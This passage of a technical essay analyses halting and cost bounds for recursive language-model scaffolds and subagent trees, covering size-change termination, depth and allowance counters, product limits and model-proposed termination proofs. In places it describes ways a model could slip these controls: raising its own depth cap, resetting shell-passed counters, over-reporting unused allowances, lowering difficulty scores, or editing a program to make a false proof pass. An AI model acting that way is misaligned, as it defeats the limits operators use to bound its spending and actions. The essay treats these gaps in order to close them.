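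The published proof goes directly from "each piece is shorter" to "each piece has a lower rank", but that step depends on the even split. Removing 100,000 tokens from the text above makes it shorter but leaves its rank at 5. Length is enough to prove halting, because it is already a ranking function if every piece is shorter than the text it came from. The logarithm also gives the depth of the recursion, and from that the number of calls.

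A2 doesn't guarantee that pieces are shorter. A splitter that cuts only at file boundaries always returns, but if the text is one large file, the only piece is the whole file, and `solve` calls itself on the same text forever. Roy and colleagues mention "mild conditions on the splitting operator" in their introduction, and the condition that matters is that each piece is shorter than the text it was cut from. The scaffold can enforce this by comparing lengths after each cut.

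### Whether the number of calls is exact

Roy and colleagues state that λ-RLM makes exactly kᵈ + 1 model calls, where d is the rank of the full text, but rounding can make this count wrong. A text of 64,001 tokens has rank 2 under the settings above, so the formula gives five calls. The first cut produces pieces of 32,001 and 32,000 tokens, and only the longer one needs another cut. The program therefore makes four calls in total, three of them leaf calls.

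Pruning lowers the number of calls much further. In the plans for search tasks, code checks a preview of each piece and discards those that look irrelevant. If it discards half of the million-token text after the first cut, 16 leaf calls remain. The program also skips the recursion if the whole text fits in the context window, even when it is longer than τ. The guarantee still holds because kᵈ + 1 remains an upper limit.

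The limit fails when the model also merges results. Adding up category counts takes only arithmetic, but merging two summaries into one takes a model. The plans for summarising and for "multi-hop" questions, which combine facts from several documents, both include such a step. `reduce` merges two results at a time, so turning kᵈ leaf results into one takes kᵈ − 1 merges. If the model performs all of them, the total is

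kᵈ + (kᵈ − 1) + 1 = 2kᵈ.

That is 64 calls for the million-token text, nearly twice the stated 33. A plan that merges all the leaf results in a single call at the end, as the detailed multi-hop algorithm does, would make 34. Roy and colleagues measured how merging by the model affects running time by having the model merge results in a counting task that didn't need it. With Qwen3-8B, the average run went from 62 to 108 seconds and accuracy fell by 4.7 points.

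Counting the extra calls is easy, but proving that they return is harder because A1 covers only inputs that fit in the context window. The leaves fit because code cuts them to size, although τ has to leave room for the instructions. A merging prompt is made of earlier outputs, whose length depends on the model. Two summaries of 20,000 tokens each exceed a 32,000-token window, as do 32 extracts of 1,500 tokens each, and A1 then doesn't guarantee that the call returns.

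This also puts A2 in doubt. The proof uses A2 to conclude that `reduce` halts, but `reduce` runs whatever merging function it receives. If that function calls a model, merging is no longer deterministic and is guaranteed to return only when A1 applies. Capping the output length repairs the proof. If the window holds 32,000 tokens and the instructions take 2,000, the scaffold can cut every result to 15,000 tokens so that any two fit in the window with the instructions.

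Ehrlich and Blackman (2026) use a cap of this kind in LCM, a memory system for coding agents that they present as an alternative to RLM. When LCM asks a model to summarise old messages, it checks that the summary is shorter than the original. If not, it asks for bullet points at half the target length, and if that fails too, code truncates the text to 512 tokens. This last step needs no model, but it shortens only texts longer than 512 tokens. The published loop keeps compacting the oldest block until the history fits, so if that block is already a 400-token summary, the loop could repeat without making progress.

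The value of k affects cost but not halting. Roy and colleagues present a proof that k = 2 has the lowest cost, but the proof minimises only an upper limit on that cost. With k = 32, the million-token text needs one cut and the same 32 leaf calls. If merging k results has a cost of k units, as they assume, the total merging cost is 32 units with k = 32 and 62 with k = 2. Their worked example uses k = 5 on a text of 131,000 tokens, which takes five leaf calls where k = 2 would take eight. In a test with random values of k, they describe k = 2 as an unlucky draw because it leaves too few pieces.

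### The comparison with RLM

Roy and colleagues compared λ-RLM with RLM on nine open-weight models and four tasks. The tasks were finding a phrase in unrelated text (S-NIAH), labelling and counting entries (OOLONG), comparing pairs of entries (OOLONG-Pairs) and answering questions about a code repository (CodeQA). λ-RLM was more accurate in 29 of the 36 combinations and faster in all of them. The averages below come from their results for each model:

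| Tier | Models | Accuracy, RLM | Accuracy, λ-RLM | Latency, RLM | Latency, λ-RLM | λ-RLM wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B | 12.3% | 32.5% | 249 s | 61 s | 12 of 12 |
| Medium | Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.3-70B, Mixtral-8x22B | 31.9% | 48.4% | 194 s | 48 s | 11 of 12 |
| Strong | Qwen3-235B, Llama-3.1-405B, Codestral-22B | 47.6% | 53.8% | 135 s | 39 s | 6 of 12 |

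λ-RLM's run times also varied less. Its slowest run took 4.3 times as long as its fastest, compared with 8.9 times for RLM. But the results cover accuracy and latency, not the number of calls, so they don't test the formula. Latency is a poor substitute for call counts because it depends on the implementation. For example, Zhang and colleagues warn that their RLM makes all its calls one after another.

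Some results are hard to reconcile with the published algorithm. Five of the nine models have windows of 128,000 tokens, and the OOLONG texts were no longer than that. The algorithm should have sent those texts to the model without splitting them, which would make λ-RLM almost the same as asking the model directly. Yet Llama-3.1-8B scored 45.7% with λ-RLM and 14.3% when asked directly. The tested program presumably started splitting texts well below the window size, in which case the published window sizes don't determine how many calls it made.

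The direct scores on S-NIAH are also surprisingly low, at 35.2% or less. Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, reported scores of 100% for both DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2 on the same kind of task, though with only 20 samples.

All nine models date from 2024 or 2025, and λ-RLM's advantage in accuracy shrinks as models get stronger, so the advantage may be smaller or absent with current models. No independent replication of λ-RLM seems to have appeared by early December 2026. A later paper, *DISCO*, also found the baseline, RLM, ineffective with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, which suggests that λ-RLM's largest gains came against a method that small models can hardly use.

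It is also unclear how much recursion helps. *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) reports that a model which revises its own programs, without calling other models, can beat RLM in both accuracy and time on texts of 131,000 tokens or more. That method would need only a single loop with a step cap. In Wang's tests, going from depth 1 to depth 2 cut DeepSeek's accuracy on OOLONG from 42.1% to 33.7%. On S-NIAH, its average time rose from 3.6 seconds without RLM to 89.3 at depth 1 and 344.5 at depth 2. Zhang and colleagues found that greater depth helped GPT-5 on OOLONG-Pairs, where it scored 76.0 at depth 3, but hurt Qwen3-Coder on OOLONG. They attribute the drop to Qwen3-Coder's syntax errors, which spread when sub-calls also write code. λ-RLM can go five levels deep without this problem because no level runs model-written code. As recently as November, *Language Model Harnesses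 can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) ran RLM at depth 1.

Knowing the number of calls also doesn't guarantee a right answer. In the worst case, one wrong leaf makes the result wrong, so if each of the 32 leaves is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, the result is right only 19% of the time. Roy and colleagues' accuracy theorem is consistent with this, but they also claim that accuracy falls only as a power of the text's length. That claim depends on counting the tree's five levels instead of its 32 leaves, which would give 77%. In many tasks, errors do less harm than in the worst case, since a count can be nearly right when a few labels are wrong.

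### What the fixed structure gives up

RLM beat λ-RLM in seven comparisons. Four were on CodeQA, with Qwen3-235B, Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-3.1-405B and Codestral-22B. The other three were on S-NIAH with Llama-3.1-405B and on OOLONG with Llama-3.1-405B and Codestral-22B. Most of the margins were small, from 2.1 to 4.5 points, but on CodeQA Llama-3.1-405B scored 62.1% with RLM and 55.7% with λ-RLM. Roy and colleagues attribute λ-RLM's losses to strategies that its operators can't express, such as splitting code by function or returning to a file after reading another.

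This matters for questions about code, where a function in piece 3 may call another defined in piece 17. λ-RLM reads the pieces separately, and the merging step gets only what each leaf returned. If the leaf for piece 17 left out the definition because nothing in its own text made it look important, the program can't go back for it. An RLM can search for the function's name and read the definition, but because it is free to look again, it can also run forever.

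The scaffold could allow limited rereading by letting the model request another pass over the text with a new question, up to, say, three passes in total. The pair (passes left, rank) then decreases lexicographically along every chain of calls. For the million-token text with model-based merging, three passes take at most 192 calls, plus the calls in which the model decides whether to request another pass. This would cover the example with the two functions, though not everything an RLM can do.

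Ehrlich and Blackman compare RLM's freedom to the unrestricted GOTO statements of early programming, but they try to keep more of it. In LCM, a subagent may delegate work to another subagent if it declares which part it is delegating and which part it will keep. The system rejects the request if the subagent would keep nothing. They call this recursion "well-founded" and conclude that it needs no depth limit. But the model writes these declarations itself, and the rule as described doesn't measure whether the new task is smaller than the old one. A subagent could delegate "write the report" and keep "check the result", and the next one could do the same. Ehrlich and Blackman saw no runaway delegation in their tests, but this is only evidence about how the model usually behaves. λ-RLM's guarantee is stronger because its scaffold measures the length of each piece itself.

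## Agents that start copies of themselves

When an agent hands part of its work to a subagent, the scaffold can rarely measure whether the task has become smaller. For example, it has no useful measure of size that shrinks when "find out why the login page is slow" becomes "check the database queries". The scaffold can instead count allowances that it sets itself, such as the number of further layers of subagents or the number of retries left. But one of these often rises when the other falls. A new subagent has one fewer layer available than its parent, but it usually starts with a full set of retries, so neither number falls at every call.

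*The Size-Change Principle for Program Termination* (Lee, Jones and Ben-Amram, 2001) gives a test for whether recursive programs terminate. A program passes if every infinite sequence of calls would make some value in a well-founded order fall infinitely often without ever rising. This is impossible, so the program cannot make infinitely many calls. The falling value may differ from one sequence to the next, and the test doesn't require guessing a ranking function first.

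### A planner and a worker

The scaffold below is an invented example with two kinds of agent. A planner hands a task to a worker, and the worker may retry or start a new planner for part of the task. Here d is the number of further layers of planners allowed, b is the number of calls remaining in the current layer, and B is a constant.

```
def planner(d, b):
    if b > 0:
        worker(d, b - 1)            # call 1: hand over the task

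def worker(d, b):
    choice = model(...)
    if choice == "retry" and b > 0:
        worker(d, b - 1)            # call 2: try again
    elif choice == "delegate" and d > 0:
        planner(d - 1, B)           # call 3: start a new planner
```

The model picks the branch, but the code does all the arithmetic. Call 3 refills b, and calls 1 and 2 leave d alone.

Lee and colleagues describe each call with a size-change graph, which has the caller's parameters on one side and the called function's parameters on the other. An arc connects two parameters wherever the code guarantees a relation between their values. A strict arc, d > d′, means that the new value is always smaller than the old one, and a non-strict arc, d ≥ d′, means that it is never larger. Calls 1 and 2 both have the arcs d ≥ d′ and b > b′. Call 3 has only d > d′, because B may be larger than the old b.

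An arc has to hold in every run where the call happens, because a false arc can lead to a "proof" that a program halts when it actually runs forever. Leaving out a true arc is always safe, although the proof may then fail for lack of information.

### Composing the calls

To see what happens over several calls, we compose their graphs. If one call has an arc from x to y and the next has an arc from y to z, the combined graph has an arc from x to z, which is strict if either of those arcs is. For example, call 3 followed by call 1 leads from a worker to a planner to another worker. The value d falls and then stays the same, so the combined graph has the arc d > d′. It has no arc for b because call 3 has none.

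Repeating this until nothing new appears gives the closure, which here has only six graphs:

| From and to | Arcs | Shortest sequence of calls |
|---|---|---|
| planner to worker | d ≥ d′, b > b′ | 1 |
| worker to worker | d ≥ d′, b > b′ | 2 |
| worker to planner | d > d′ | 3 |
| planner to planner | d > d′ | 1, 3 |
| worker to worker | d > d′ | 3, 1 |
| planner to worker | d > d′ | 1, 3, 1 |

The test requires every idempotent graph, meaning one that stays the same when composed with itself, to have a strict arc from some parameter to itself. Only graphs that start and end at the same function can be idempotent. There are three of these, the planner-to-planner graph and the two worker-to-worker graphs, and all three are idempotent. The graph for pure retrying has a strict arc from b to itself, and the other two have one from d to itself, so the scaffold passes.

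These graphs are enough because the closure is finite. By Ramsey's theorem, we can cut any infinite sequence of calls, from some point on, into segments that all compose to the same idempotent graph. If that graph has a strict arc from x to x, then x falls in every segment, which cannot continue forever. The argument is easy to check directly in this scaffold. An infinite run would either delegate infinitely often, lowering d each time and never raising it, or eventually stop delegating and only retry, lowering b each time.

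A graph that isn't idempotent doesn't need such an arc. Suppose an agent with two allowances (m, n) calls a copy of itself with (n, m − 1). Neither parameter has an arc to itself, because the allowances swap places. But after two calls, each allowance is back in its original place and 1 smaller. Lee and colleagues point out that their test handles swapped arguments and indirect calls without special treatment.

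The planner and worker also have an ordinary ranking function, the pair (d, b) in lexicographic order. Since B is constant, the single number d(B + 1) + b works too. If the first agent is a planner with d = 2 and B = 3, this number starts at 11, so the longest chain has 11 calls and 12 agents. According to *Size-Change Termination, Monotonicity Constraints and Ranking Functions* (2010), one can always construct a ranking function from graphs that pass the test.

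If the model could choose the refill instead of getting the constant B, call 3 would still have the single arc d > d′, so the graphs would be identical and the test would still pass. The chain would still end, but its length would have no fixed limit, as in Dijkstra's loop with two counters.

The test can be slow. Between two functions with two parameters each, there are four possible arcs, each strict, non-strict or absent, which makes 3⁴ = 81 possible graphs. With five parameters each, there are 3²⁵, or about 847 billion. Lee and colleagues proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means that it can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory and is at least as hard as every other problem that can. A method that is fast on every program is therefore very unlikely to exist. Their proof translates small programs with true/false variables into recursive programs that fail the test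 exactly when the originals halt.

This probably matters little for agents. Lee and colleagues mention a method that takes only cubic time when every parameter has at most one arc in and one arc out. All six graphs above have that form. Most scaffold counters should too, because code tends to copy, lower or reset them.

### When the model judges the difficulty

A depth counter has nothing to do with the task, so it is tempting to replace it with something that does. Let t be the difficulty of the task, and let a worker delegate only parts that are easier than the whole. If the model judges the difficulty, call 3 becomes

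```
planner(model("How hard is this part, from 0 to 10?"), B)
```

Calls 1 and 2 still copy t, so they keep the arc t ≥ t′. Call 3 loses its only arc, because nothing in the code makes the new score lower than the old one. As *The strength of the SCT criterion* (2016) explains, a missing arc means that the relation is either unknown or increasing. Call 3 followed by call 1 gives a worker-to-worker graph with no arcs. Composing this graph with itself gives the same empty graph, so it is idempotent. Because it has no strict arc, the test fails.

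*Ranking Functions for Size-Change Termination II* (2009) describes the test as exact for the graphs themselves, so a failure means that some program with these graphs runs forever. That program may not be this scaffold, since the graphs might leave out something that makes the scaffold stop. In this case, though, the scaffold can run forever, because demonic nondeterminism allows a model that answers 7 every time, and that model produces an endless chain of planners.

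*AgentSpawn* (Costa, 2026) describes a coding agent that uses difficulty to decide when to delegate. It starts a child agent when a weighted score passes 0.7. The score combines how many files depend on each other, how complex the code is, how many tests fail, how full the context window is, and how uncertain the model is about its next action. None of these has to be lower for the child than for the parent. A child that breaks more tests than it fixes can reach the threshold sooner than its parent did. Costa therefore adds a depth limit to "prevent unbounded recursion", and a halting proof can use that limit instead of the score.

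Computing the score in code doesn't solve the problem if the model writes the text that the code scores. *EFFGEN* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) rates each request from 0 to 10 by fixed rules before deciding whether to split it among agents. Length counts for 15% of the score. A 15-word request gets 2 points for length and a 120-word request gets 8, a difference of 0.9 in the total score. If a scaffold applied the same rules again to subtasks that a model wrote, a careful description of a small subtask could easily score higher than the user's short request.

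The scaffold could reject any delegation where the score doesn't fall. With whole-number scores from 0 to 10, the strict arc returns and no chain can contain more than ten delegations. (Fractional scores would also need a minimum drop, since they could otherwise fall forever.) This is sound, but t is now effectively a depth counter. A model has to report a lower number to delegate, whether or not the part is easier, so the score is no longer good evidence of difficulty. Ehrlich and Blackman's rule that a subagent must declare which work it keeps has the same gap, but doesn't force a decrease.

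### Checking the values during a run

A proof from the code needs arcs that hold in every run, but a scaffold can also check the actual values as each call arrives. *Size-Change Termination as a Contract* (Nguyễn, Gilray and colleagues, 2018) turns the size-change test into a runtime check. For every function, the monitor keeps the latest arguments and the graphs of the calls that led to them. Before a function calls itself again, directly or through others, the monitor compares the old and new arguments and adds a graph with every relation it finds. It then composes each sequence of consecutive graphs. If any result is idempotent and has no strict arc from a parameter to itself, the monitor stops the program with an error.

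If planners received only a difficulty score, the monitor would allow successive scores of 8, 5 and 3. If the third score were 6 instead, the monitor would stop that planner before it started. The check is more lenient with several parameters, so the original planner and worker would never trigger it, even though b rises at every delegation.

Nguyễn and colleagues prove that every program in their monitored language ends, either with its normal result or with an error. However, the monitor can also stop programs that would have finished on their own. The planner with a score of 6, for example, might have gone on to delegate a task with a score of 2 and then finished. Jolt, a tool they compare with theirs, detects only loops that are in exactly the same state twice in a row. It would miss most agents stuck in a loop, because an agent's state includes its history, which gets longer on every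 pass.

The monitor's slowdown matters less for agents than for ordinary programs, because an agent already waits seconds for each reply. One version of the monitor slowed tight loops, such as adding up numbers, about a hundredfold, but the slowdown was negligible when a program did substantial work between calls. To save time, Nguyễn and colleagues check at exponentially growing intervals, since a program that can't keep lowering a value will fail a later check anyway. An agent scaffold shouldn't copy this, because every skipped check could mean another paid call.

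The monitor also needs an order on the values. By default, it compares integers by absolute value and treats part of a data structure as smaller than the whole. This order can't usefully compare two task descriptions in English, so a developer would have to pass a number with each description or define an order on the text. Both the monitor and the original test by Lee and colleagues rely on basic operations always returning. For an agent, those operations include model calls and shell commands, so the scaffold needs the same timeouts as a simple tool loop.

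The check is a contract, a rule attached to a particular function, and an error identifies the function whose contract failed. A developer could attach a contract to the planner without changing the rest of the scaffold. Nguyễn and colleagues also built a version that checks contracts without running the program. It found a mistake that could make a decades-old benchmark run forever, though the benchmark's usual input had never triggered it.

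### Finite chains and large trees

The monitor follows one chain of active calls at a time, so it drops a call from the record once that call returns. The test on the code also applies to chains. When each agent starts several subagents, the tree of calls can be enormous even if every chain is short, as with the loop body that called itself twice.

If every agent starts f subagents and there are D layers below the first agent, the total number of agents is 1 + f + f² + … + fᴰ. With D = 3 and f = 10, the total is 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111. Doubling f to 20 raises the total to 1 + 20 + 400 + 8,000 = 8,421. In both trees, the longest chain has four agents. If each agent makes the 20 model calls from the earlier example, with a total input cost of $3.25 per agent, input costs about $3,611 for the smaller tree and $27,368 for the larger one.

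A standard example from mathematics, the Ackermann function, shows how little a passed test can say about cost:

```
A(0, n) = n + 1
A(m, 0) = A(m - 1, 1)
A(m, n) = A(m - 1, A(m, n - 1))
```

The Ackermann function, A(m, n), has the same kinds of size-change graph as the planner and worker. In each recursive call, either m falls, or m stays the same and n falls. Lee and colleagues use the function as an example, and it passes the size-change termination test. But computing A(4, 2) would take far too many steps to finish in practice, because the result has 19,729 digits and the function reaches it by adding 1 at a time.

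A depth limit alone doesn't make the tree of agents finite. Suppose the first agent runs a loop without a step cap and starts one subagent on every pass. Every chain has two agents, but the run never ends. The size-change test detects this only if the analysis counts each new pass of an agent's loop as a call from the agent to itself. That call leaves the remaining depth d unchanged, so a termination proof needs another value that decreases on each pass, such as the number of turns left.

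Current products limit depth and the number of agents running at once. The last column below shows how many agents would exist if every agent allowed to start others started ten.

| System | Nesting | Running at once | Agents at fan-out 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, documentation from May 2026 | one layer below the main agent | 6 threads | 11 |
| AgentSpawn | parent, child, grandchild | 4 | 111 |
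| Claude Code | three layers below the main conversation | 20 subagents | 1,111 |

AgentSpawn and Claude Code both limit nesting to three levels, but AgentSpawn counts the parent as a level and Claude Code doesn't count the main conversation. If each agent starts ten others, Claude Code's limit therefore allows about ten times as many agents in total.

Costa's measurements suggest that ordinary runs stay far from the worst case. AgentSpawn used an average of 134,000 tokens per task, compared with 87,000 for a single agent. The evidence is weak because the paper describes some parts of the system in terms of what a full implementation would do.

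Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains that Claude Code agents at the depth limit don't get the tool for starting subagents. A fork, a subagent that starts with a copy of the whole conversation, keeps the tool, but the tool returns an error. The depth limit therefore doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. The documentation also states that a session has no limit on the total number of subagents. The limit of 20 applies only to subagents running at the same time, so another can start when one finishes.

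A limit on how many subagents run at once slows spending but doesn't cap it. If each subagent takes five minutes, running 8,420 of them 20 at a time takes at least 35 hours, which gives somebody a chance to notice. Some runs can exceed the limit, because resuming a finished subagent takes a slot without checking whether one is free. Claude Code doesn't enforce the limit in sessions that use ultracode mode.

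Resuming can undermine the halting proof here too, as it did for a single loop. Anthropic explains that Claude can resume a subagent that has reached its turn limit. In the invented scaffold, this adds a fourth call, from worker(d, b) to worker(d, B). If each resumption brings a fresh allowance of turns, the call's only arc is d ≥ d′. That graph is idempotent and has no strict arc, so the scaffold no longer passes the test. For the proof to hold, either the resumed agent must continue with its old count or the number of resumptions must be limited.

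*Subagents*, OpenAI's Codex documentation from May, warns that a higher depth setting can turn broad instructions into "repeated fan-out". By September, OpenAI's list of subagent settings had a limit on concurrent threads but no depth setting. Codex may still have enforced a depth limit, but anyone relying on one should test it in the version they run.

The May documentation also describes an experimental tool that starts one worker for each row of a spreadsheet file, so code can count the workers before any of them starts. With 1,000 rows, six workers at a time and the default timeout of 30 minutes per worker, the whole batch takes at most 83.5 hours. This bound holds whatever the workers do, provided that they can't start agents of their own.

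OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, limits each agent to five active children by default. The limit applies to each agent separately, so three layers could hold 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 active subagents. Changes to OpenClaw's depth cap also affect sessions that are already running, so raising the cap during a run lets existing agents start subagents that the old cap would have blocked. A proof based on d has to assume that nobody raises the cap, including an agent with permission to edit the configuration.

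### Shared, divided and copied allowances

The most direct way to limit the size of a tree of agents is to count them all together. Suppose the scaffold sets one counter to 40, subtracts 1 before it starts each agent, and starts no more once the counter reaches zero. The counter falls whenever an agent starts anywhere in the tree, so there are at most 40 agents, whatever the depth or fan-out. Each agent still needs its own step cap, because the counter doesn't fall when a running agent takes a step.

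*Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a pool of tokens that all subagent threads in Codex share. One setting determines the size of the pool, for example 100,000 tokens. Input and output both count toward it, and cached tokens count in full even though they cost less. OpenAI's list of subagent settings doesn't include this one, so it may not exist in current versions.

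Subagents running in parallel can exceed a shared token pool if they report their use afterwards, as in Vaughan's example. If six agents all see that 5,000 tokens remain and each uses 5,000, the total goes 25,000 over the limit. To prevent this, the scaffold has to check the balance and reserve the tokens in one step that no other agent can interrupt.

Alternatively, each parent can divide its allowance. An agent with allowance b uses 1 for itself and splits at most b − 1 among its children. With 40, the first agent can give 13 to each of three children, each child can give 4 to each of three grandchildren, and each grandchild can start three agents with an allowance of 1. That makes 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 agents. The limit holds for any split, because if each child's tree has no more agents than the child's allowance, the whole tree has at most 1 + (b − 1) = b agents.

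A divided allowance needs no shared counter, and one bad branch can't use up what the others need, as it could with a shared pool. But the division may give too little to the branch that needs the most. If finding the cause of a bug takes 30 agents in the first branch, that branch stops at 13, even if the others have plenty left. A shared pool would let that branch continue the search.

A subagent can return its unused allowance to its parent. The number of unspent units in the whole tree still falls by 1 whenever an agent starts, and moving units between parent and child doesn't change it. The scaffold has to calculate the refund, because a subagent could report more unused units than it has.

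Copying an allowance to each child is a much weaker limit than dividing it among them, and it can happen by accident. *Quine* (Ke, 2026) presents agents that run as ordinary operating-system processes and start copies of themselves. Each child inherits an independent copy of its parent's environment variables, which are small named settings. If a budget of 40 were stored there, every child would also get 40. Even if each child's budget were 1 lower than its parent's, it would limit only the depth of nesting, like the counter in λ_A.

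The model could also change such a counter. Quine's agents can run shell commands, including one that starts another copy of Quine. A shell command can set environment variables for the program it starts, so the model could set the new copy's counter to any value. To keep the strict arc, the scaffold would have to store the counter where the shell can't change it.

We can still use depth counters and other copied allowances to prove that agents running in parallel halt, but not by adding them up. If an agent with depth allowance 3 starts two children with allowance 2 and then finishes, the sum rises from 3 to 4. The same step is a decrease in the multiset order, which Nachum Dershowitz and Zohar Manna introduced in 1979. A multiset is a collection that may contain the same value several times. One multiset is below another if we can get it by removing some values and adding any finite number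 of smaller ones in their place. If the order on the values is well-founded, so is the order on the multisets.

The allowances of the running agents then go from {3} to {2, 2} to {2, 1, 1}, and each multiset is below the one before it. This holds whichever agent acts next, so the proof covers every possible timing.

Real agents usually keep running after they start a subagent, so the multiset goes from {3} to {3, 2}, which is not a decrease. The parent's value has to fall too, so we can rank each agent by the pair (layers left, turns left). An agent at (3, 20) that uses a turn to start four subagents becomes (3, 19) and adds four copies of (2, 20). All five pairs are below (3, 20) in lexicographic order, so the multiset falls. If an agent uses a turn without starting anything, only its own pair falls, so the multiset still falls.

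With a depth limit, a turn limit for every agent and timeouts, the whole tree therefore halts, however many subagents a single reply starts. The tree's size does depend on how many each reply can start. If the scaffold accepts up to five subagents per turn, an agent with 20 turns can start 100, and three layers below the first agent allow 1 + 100 + 10,000 + 1,000,000 = 1,010,101 agents. Adding the shared counter of 40 limits the same scaffold to 40 agents.

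## Orchestration scripts written by the model

The counters in the last section work because ordinary code, written in advance, starts every subagent. Some agents now write that code during a run. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer and Paul, 2026) describes a parent agent that writes a script to start subagents and collect their results. Every subagent has the same tools as the parent, so it can write and run a script of its own. The design extends Recursive Language Models, in which model-written code calls a model that has no tools.

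### Two ways to start a subagent

For one to five subtasks, the parent makes an ordinary tool call for each, and the scaffold runs a subagent. For larger jobs, it writes a Python program and runs it with its shell tool. Lumer and Paul's example is a document with 1,772 labelled entries in 536,000 tokens. A simplified script for it might be

```
entries = read_entries("data.txt")
jobs    = [Task("Label this entry: " + e) for e in entries]
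labels  = run_in_parallel(jobs)
print(count(labels))
```

Each `Task` starts a subagent with its own context and workspace. The parent gets only the printed output, after all the subagents have finished.

The second way gets around the limit on tool calls per reply, which earlier bounds relied on. Model providers set this limit, and a scaffold can set its own, k. But a script runs as one shell command, so it counts as a single tool call even if it starts thousands of subagents. Lumer and Paul present this as an advantage, because the number of subagents can grow with the data. It also means that one tool call no longer has a maximum cost, so to bound the total cost, the scaffold has to count agents inside `Task` instead.

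The parent's prompt leaves the number of subagents to the model. The only limit Lumer and Paul state is on depth, which defaults to 3. If each of the 1,772 subagents wrote a similar script, the next layer would have 3.1 million agents. A script that calls `Task` inside `while True` would never finish at any depth. Lumer and Paul don't explain how the depth counter reaches a script that runs as a separate process. If the script can set the counter, the limit has the same weakness as an environment variable in Quine.

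### Results and cost

Lumer and Paul tested the design on 199 questions from a synthetic part of OOLONG, with documents from 1,000 to 4 million tokens long. The design scored 81.4% with GPT-5 and 89.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Earlier published scores with GPT-5 were 71.8% for Codex, 64.4% for a Recursive Language Model and 59.2% for GPT-5 reading the whole document. With GPT-5, the design scored at least 86% in every length group up to 64,000 tokens, but only 53% to 80% in the longer ones. Both models date from 2025, so current models may score differently.

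Lumer and Paul attribute the gain over Codex to the scaffold, since both systems used GPT-5. That seems right, but the two scaffolds differ in more than recursion. They did not vary the depth, the number of entries per subagent or the way of starting subagents, and they don't report how often a subagent started others. Their prompts for subagents mention files and shell commands but not further agents, so perhaps few subagents did. They also report that every run produced a script, but when discussing failures they describe a few runs where the parent answered without one.

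They give no token counts or running times. If each of the 1,772 subagents reads 5,000 tokens, including instructions, the total is 8.9 million tokens. At the earlier example price of $0.01 per thousand tokens, that costs about $89, compared with $5.36 for reading the document once.

*Spine* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the cost of recursive delegation on long programming projects. With GPT-5.6 Sol, agents that delegated recursively completed 17 of 98 milestones, and ordinary Codex completed 14. The paper's own system, in which one agent can handle nested subtasks itself, completed 19 for about a quarter of the recursive agents' cost. Judging by the savings the paper reports against each alternative, the recursive agents cost about 2.6 times as much as Codex. In one recursive run, the parent agent made 12 calls just to wait for its children. Delegation may be more worthwhile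 for thousands of independent entries than for programming steps that depend on each other.

### When a proof becomes possible

A termination proof made at deployment can't cover a script the model hasn't written yet. The code that exists at deployment runs whatever script the model later writes, and that script could loop forever.

Tools that check agent workflows in advance therefore need the workflow to exist in advance. *Agentproof* (2026) describes one that extracts a graph of steps from a framework's source code and finds defects such as a step with no way out. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, come closer to a halting proof with a cost bound. In their system, a manifest (a file that declares the steps) gives each step v a maximum number of attempts, m_v. A failed step may send work back to an earlier one, which restores the attempts already used, but the whole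 run allows only R such repairs. The pair (repairs left, attempts left) falls lexicographically, and the total number of attempts is at most

(R + 1) × Σ m_v.

Five steps with three attempts each and a repair budget of R = 2 allow at most 45 attempts, and an operator can calculate this limit before the run. The repair budget has to cover the whole run. Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that if each step had its own budget, two steps could cause each other to rerun forever without either budget running out.

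One advantage of a generated script over a plain tool loop is that its control flow is complete before the first line runs. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues for moving control into code on these grounds, since a `for` loop runs n times "because the language runtime guarantees it". Even a `for` loop needs checking, because in Python it runs forever if its body keeps adding items to the list it is looping over. But the scaffold could hold back every script until a person or program has supplied a proof that it halts and a checker has accepted the proof.

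### Guessing a proof and checking it

The model that writes the script could also supply the termination proof. In a guess-and-check system, a model proposes a ranking function or a loop bound, and a separate checker tests it. If the checker is sound, meaning that it never accepts a false proof, a wrong or even dishonest guess wastes time but can't lead the system to approve a program that runs forever.

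Kamath and colleagues (2024) used this approach for C programs in *Leveraging LLMs for Program Verification*, with the verifier Frama-C as the checker. Three works from 2026 extend it.

*LLM-Guided Loop Bound Generation for Program Termination Verification*, an ICML paper, presents LIFT, a tool that prompts a model for an upper limit on the number of passes through a loop. A formal checker tests the limit. If the check fails, LIFT analyses the failure and gives the model feedback for another attempt. LIFT proved that 152 of 171 public benchmark programs terminate. When Li and colleagues ran it with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and at most six model queries per program, it proved termination for 140 of 170, apparently the same collection without one program that never halts. They add that LIFT needs someone to prepare each program by hand.

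Li and colleagues' own tool, which proved 333 of 358 programs, asks for ranking functions. The model fills four marked slots around a loop: one declares variables for the old and new ranks, two update them, and the last holds assertions that the rank falls and stays within its limits. Three checks follow, and the loop `x = x - y; y = y + 1` from the first section shows why each is necessary:

- The model might change the program. One answer replaced `x = x - y` with `x = x - 1`, which makes x a valid rank for the wrong loop. The first check compares the code with the original.
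- The model might leave out an assertion. Another answer used −y and then x as the rank, where −y falls until it is negative and x falls from then on. But it never asserted that x falls, so a version of the loop in which x grows forever would have satisfied its assertions. The second check looks for missing conditions.
- The assertions might be false. A third answer used x − 2 in place of x. At x = 1 and y = 1, both parts of the rank are already −1, but the loop still has a pass to run. The verifier found this case, and with it as feedback the model produced a correct rank.

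These checks rejected 24 answers on the 170 programs from the shared collection. The tool proved 302 of the 358 programs with a single query and 331 within three. A successful proof took 57 seconds on average, and the model cost about 1.5 cents per program on the shared collection, which is little compared with the cost of running a script that may start hundreds of agents.

A ranking function can overestimate the number of iterations, as the sum did in Gasarch's three-variable loop, though Li and colleagues prefer ranking functions to loop bounds partly because they consider them exact. A loop bound is only an upper limit, but it seems more useful for agents because multiplying it by a price per iteration gives a maximum cost.

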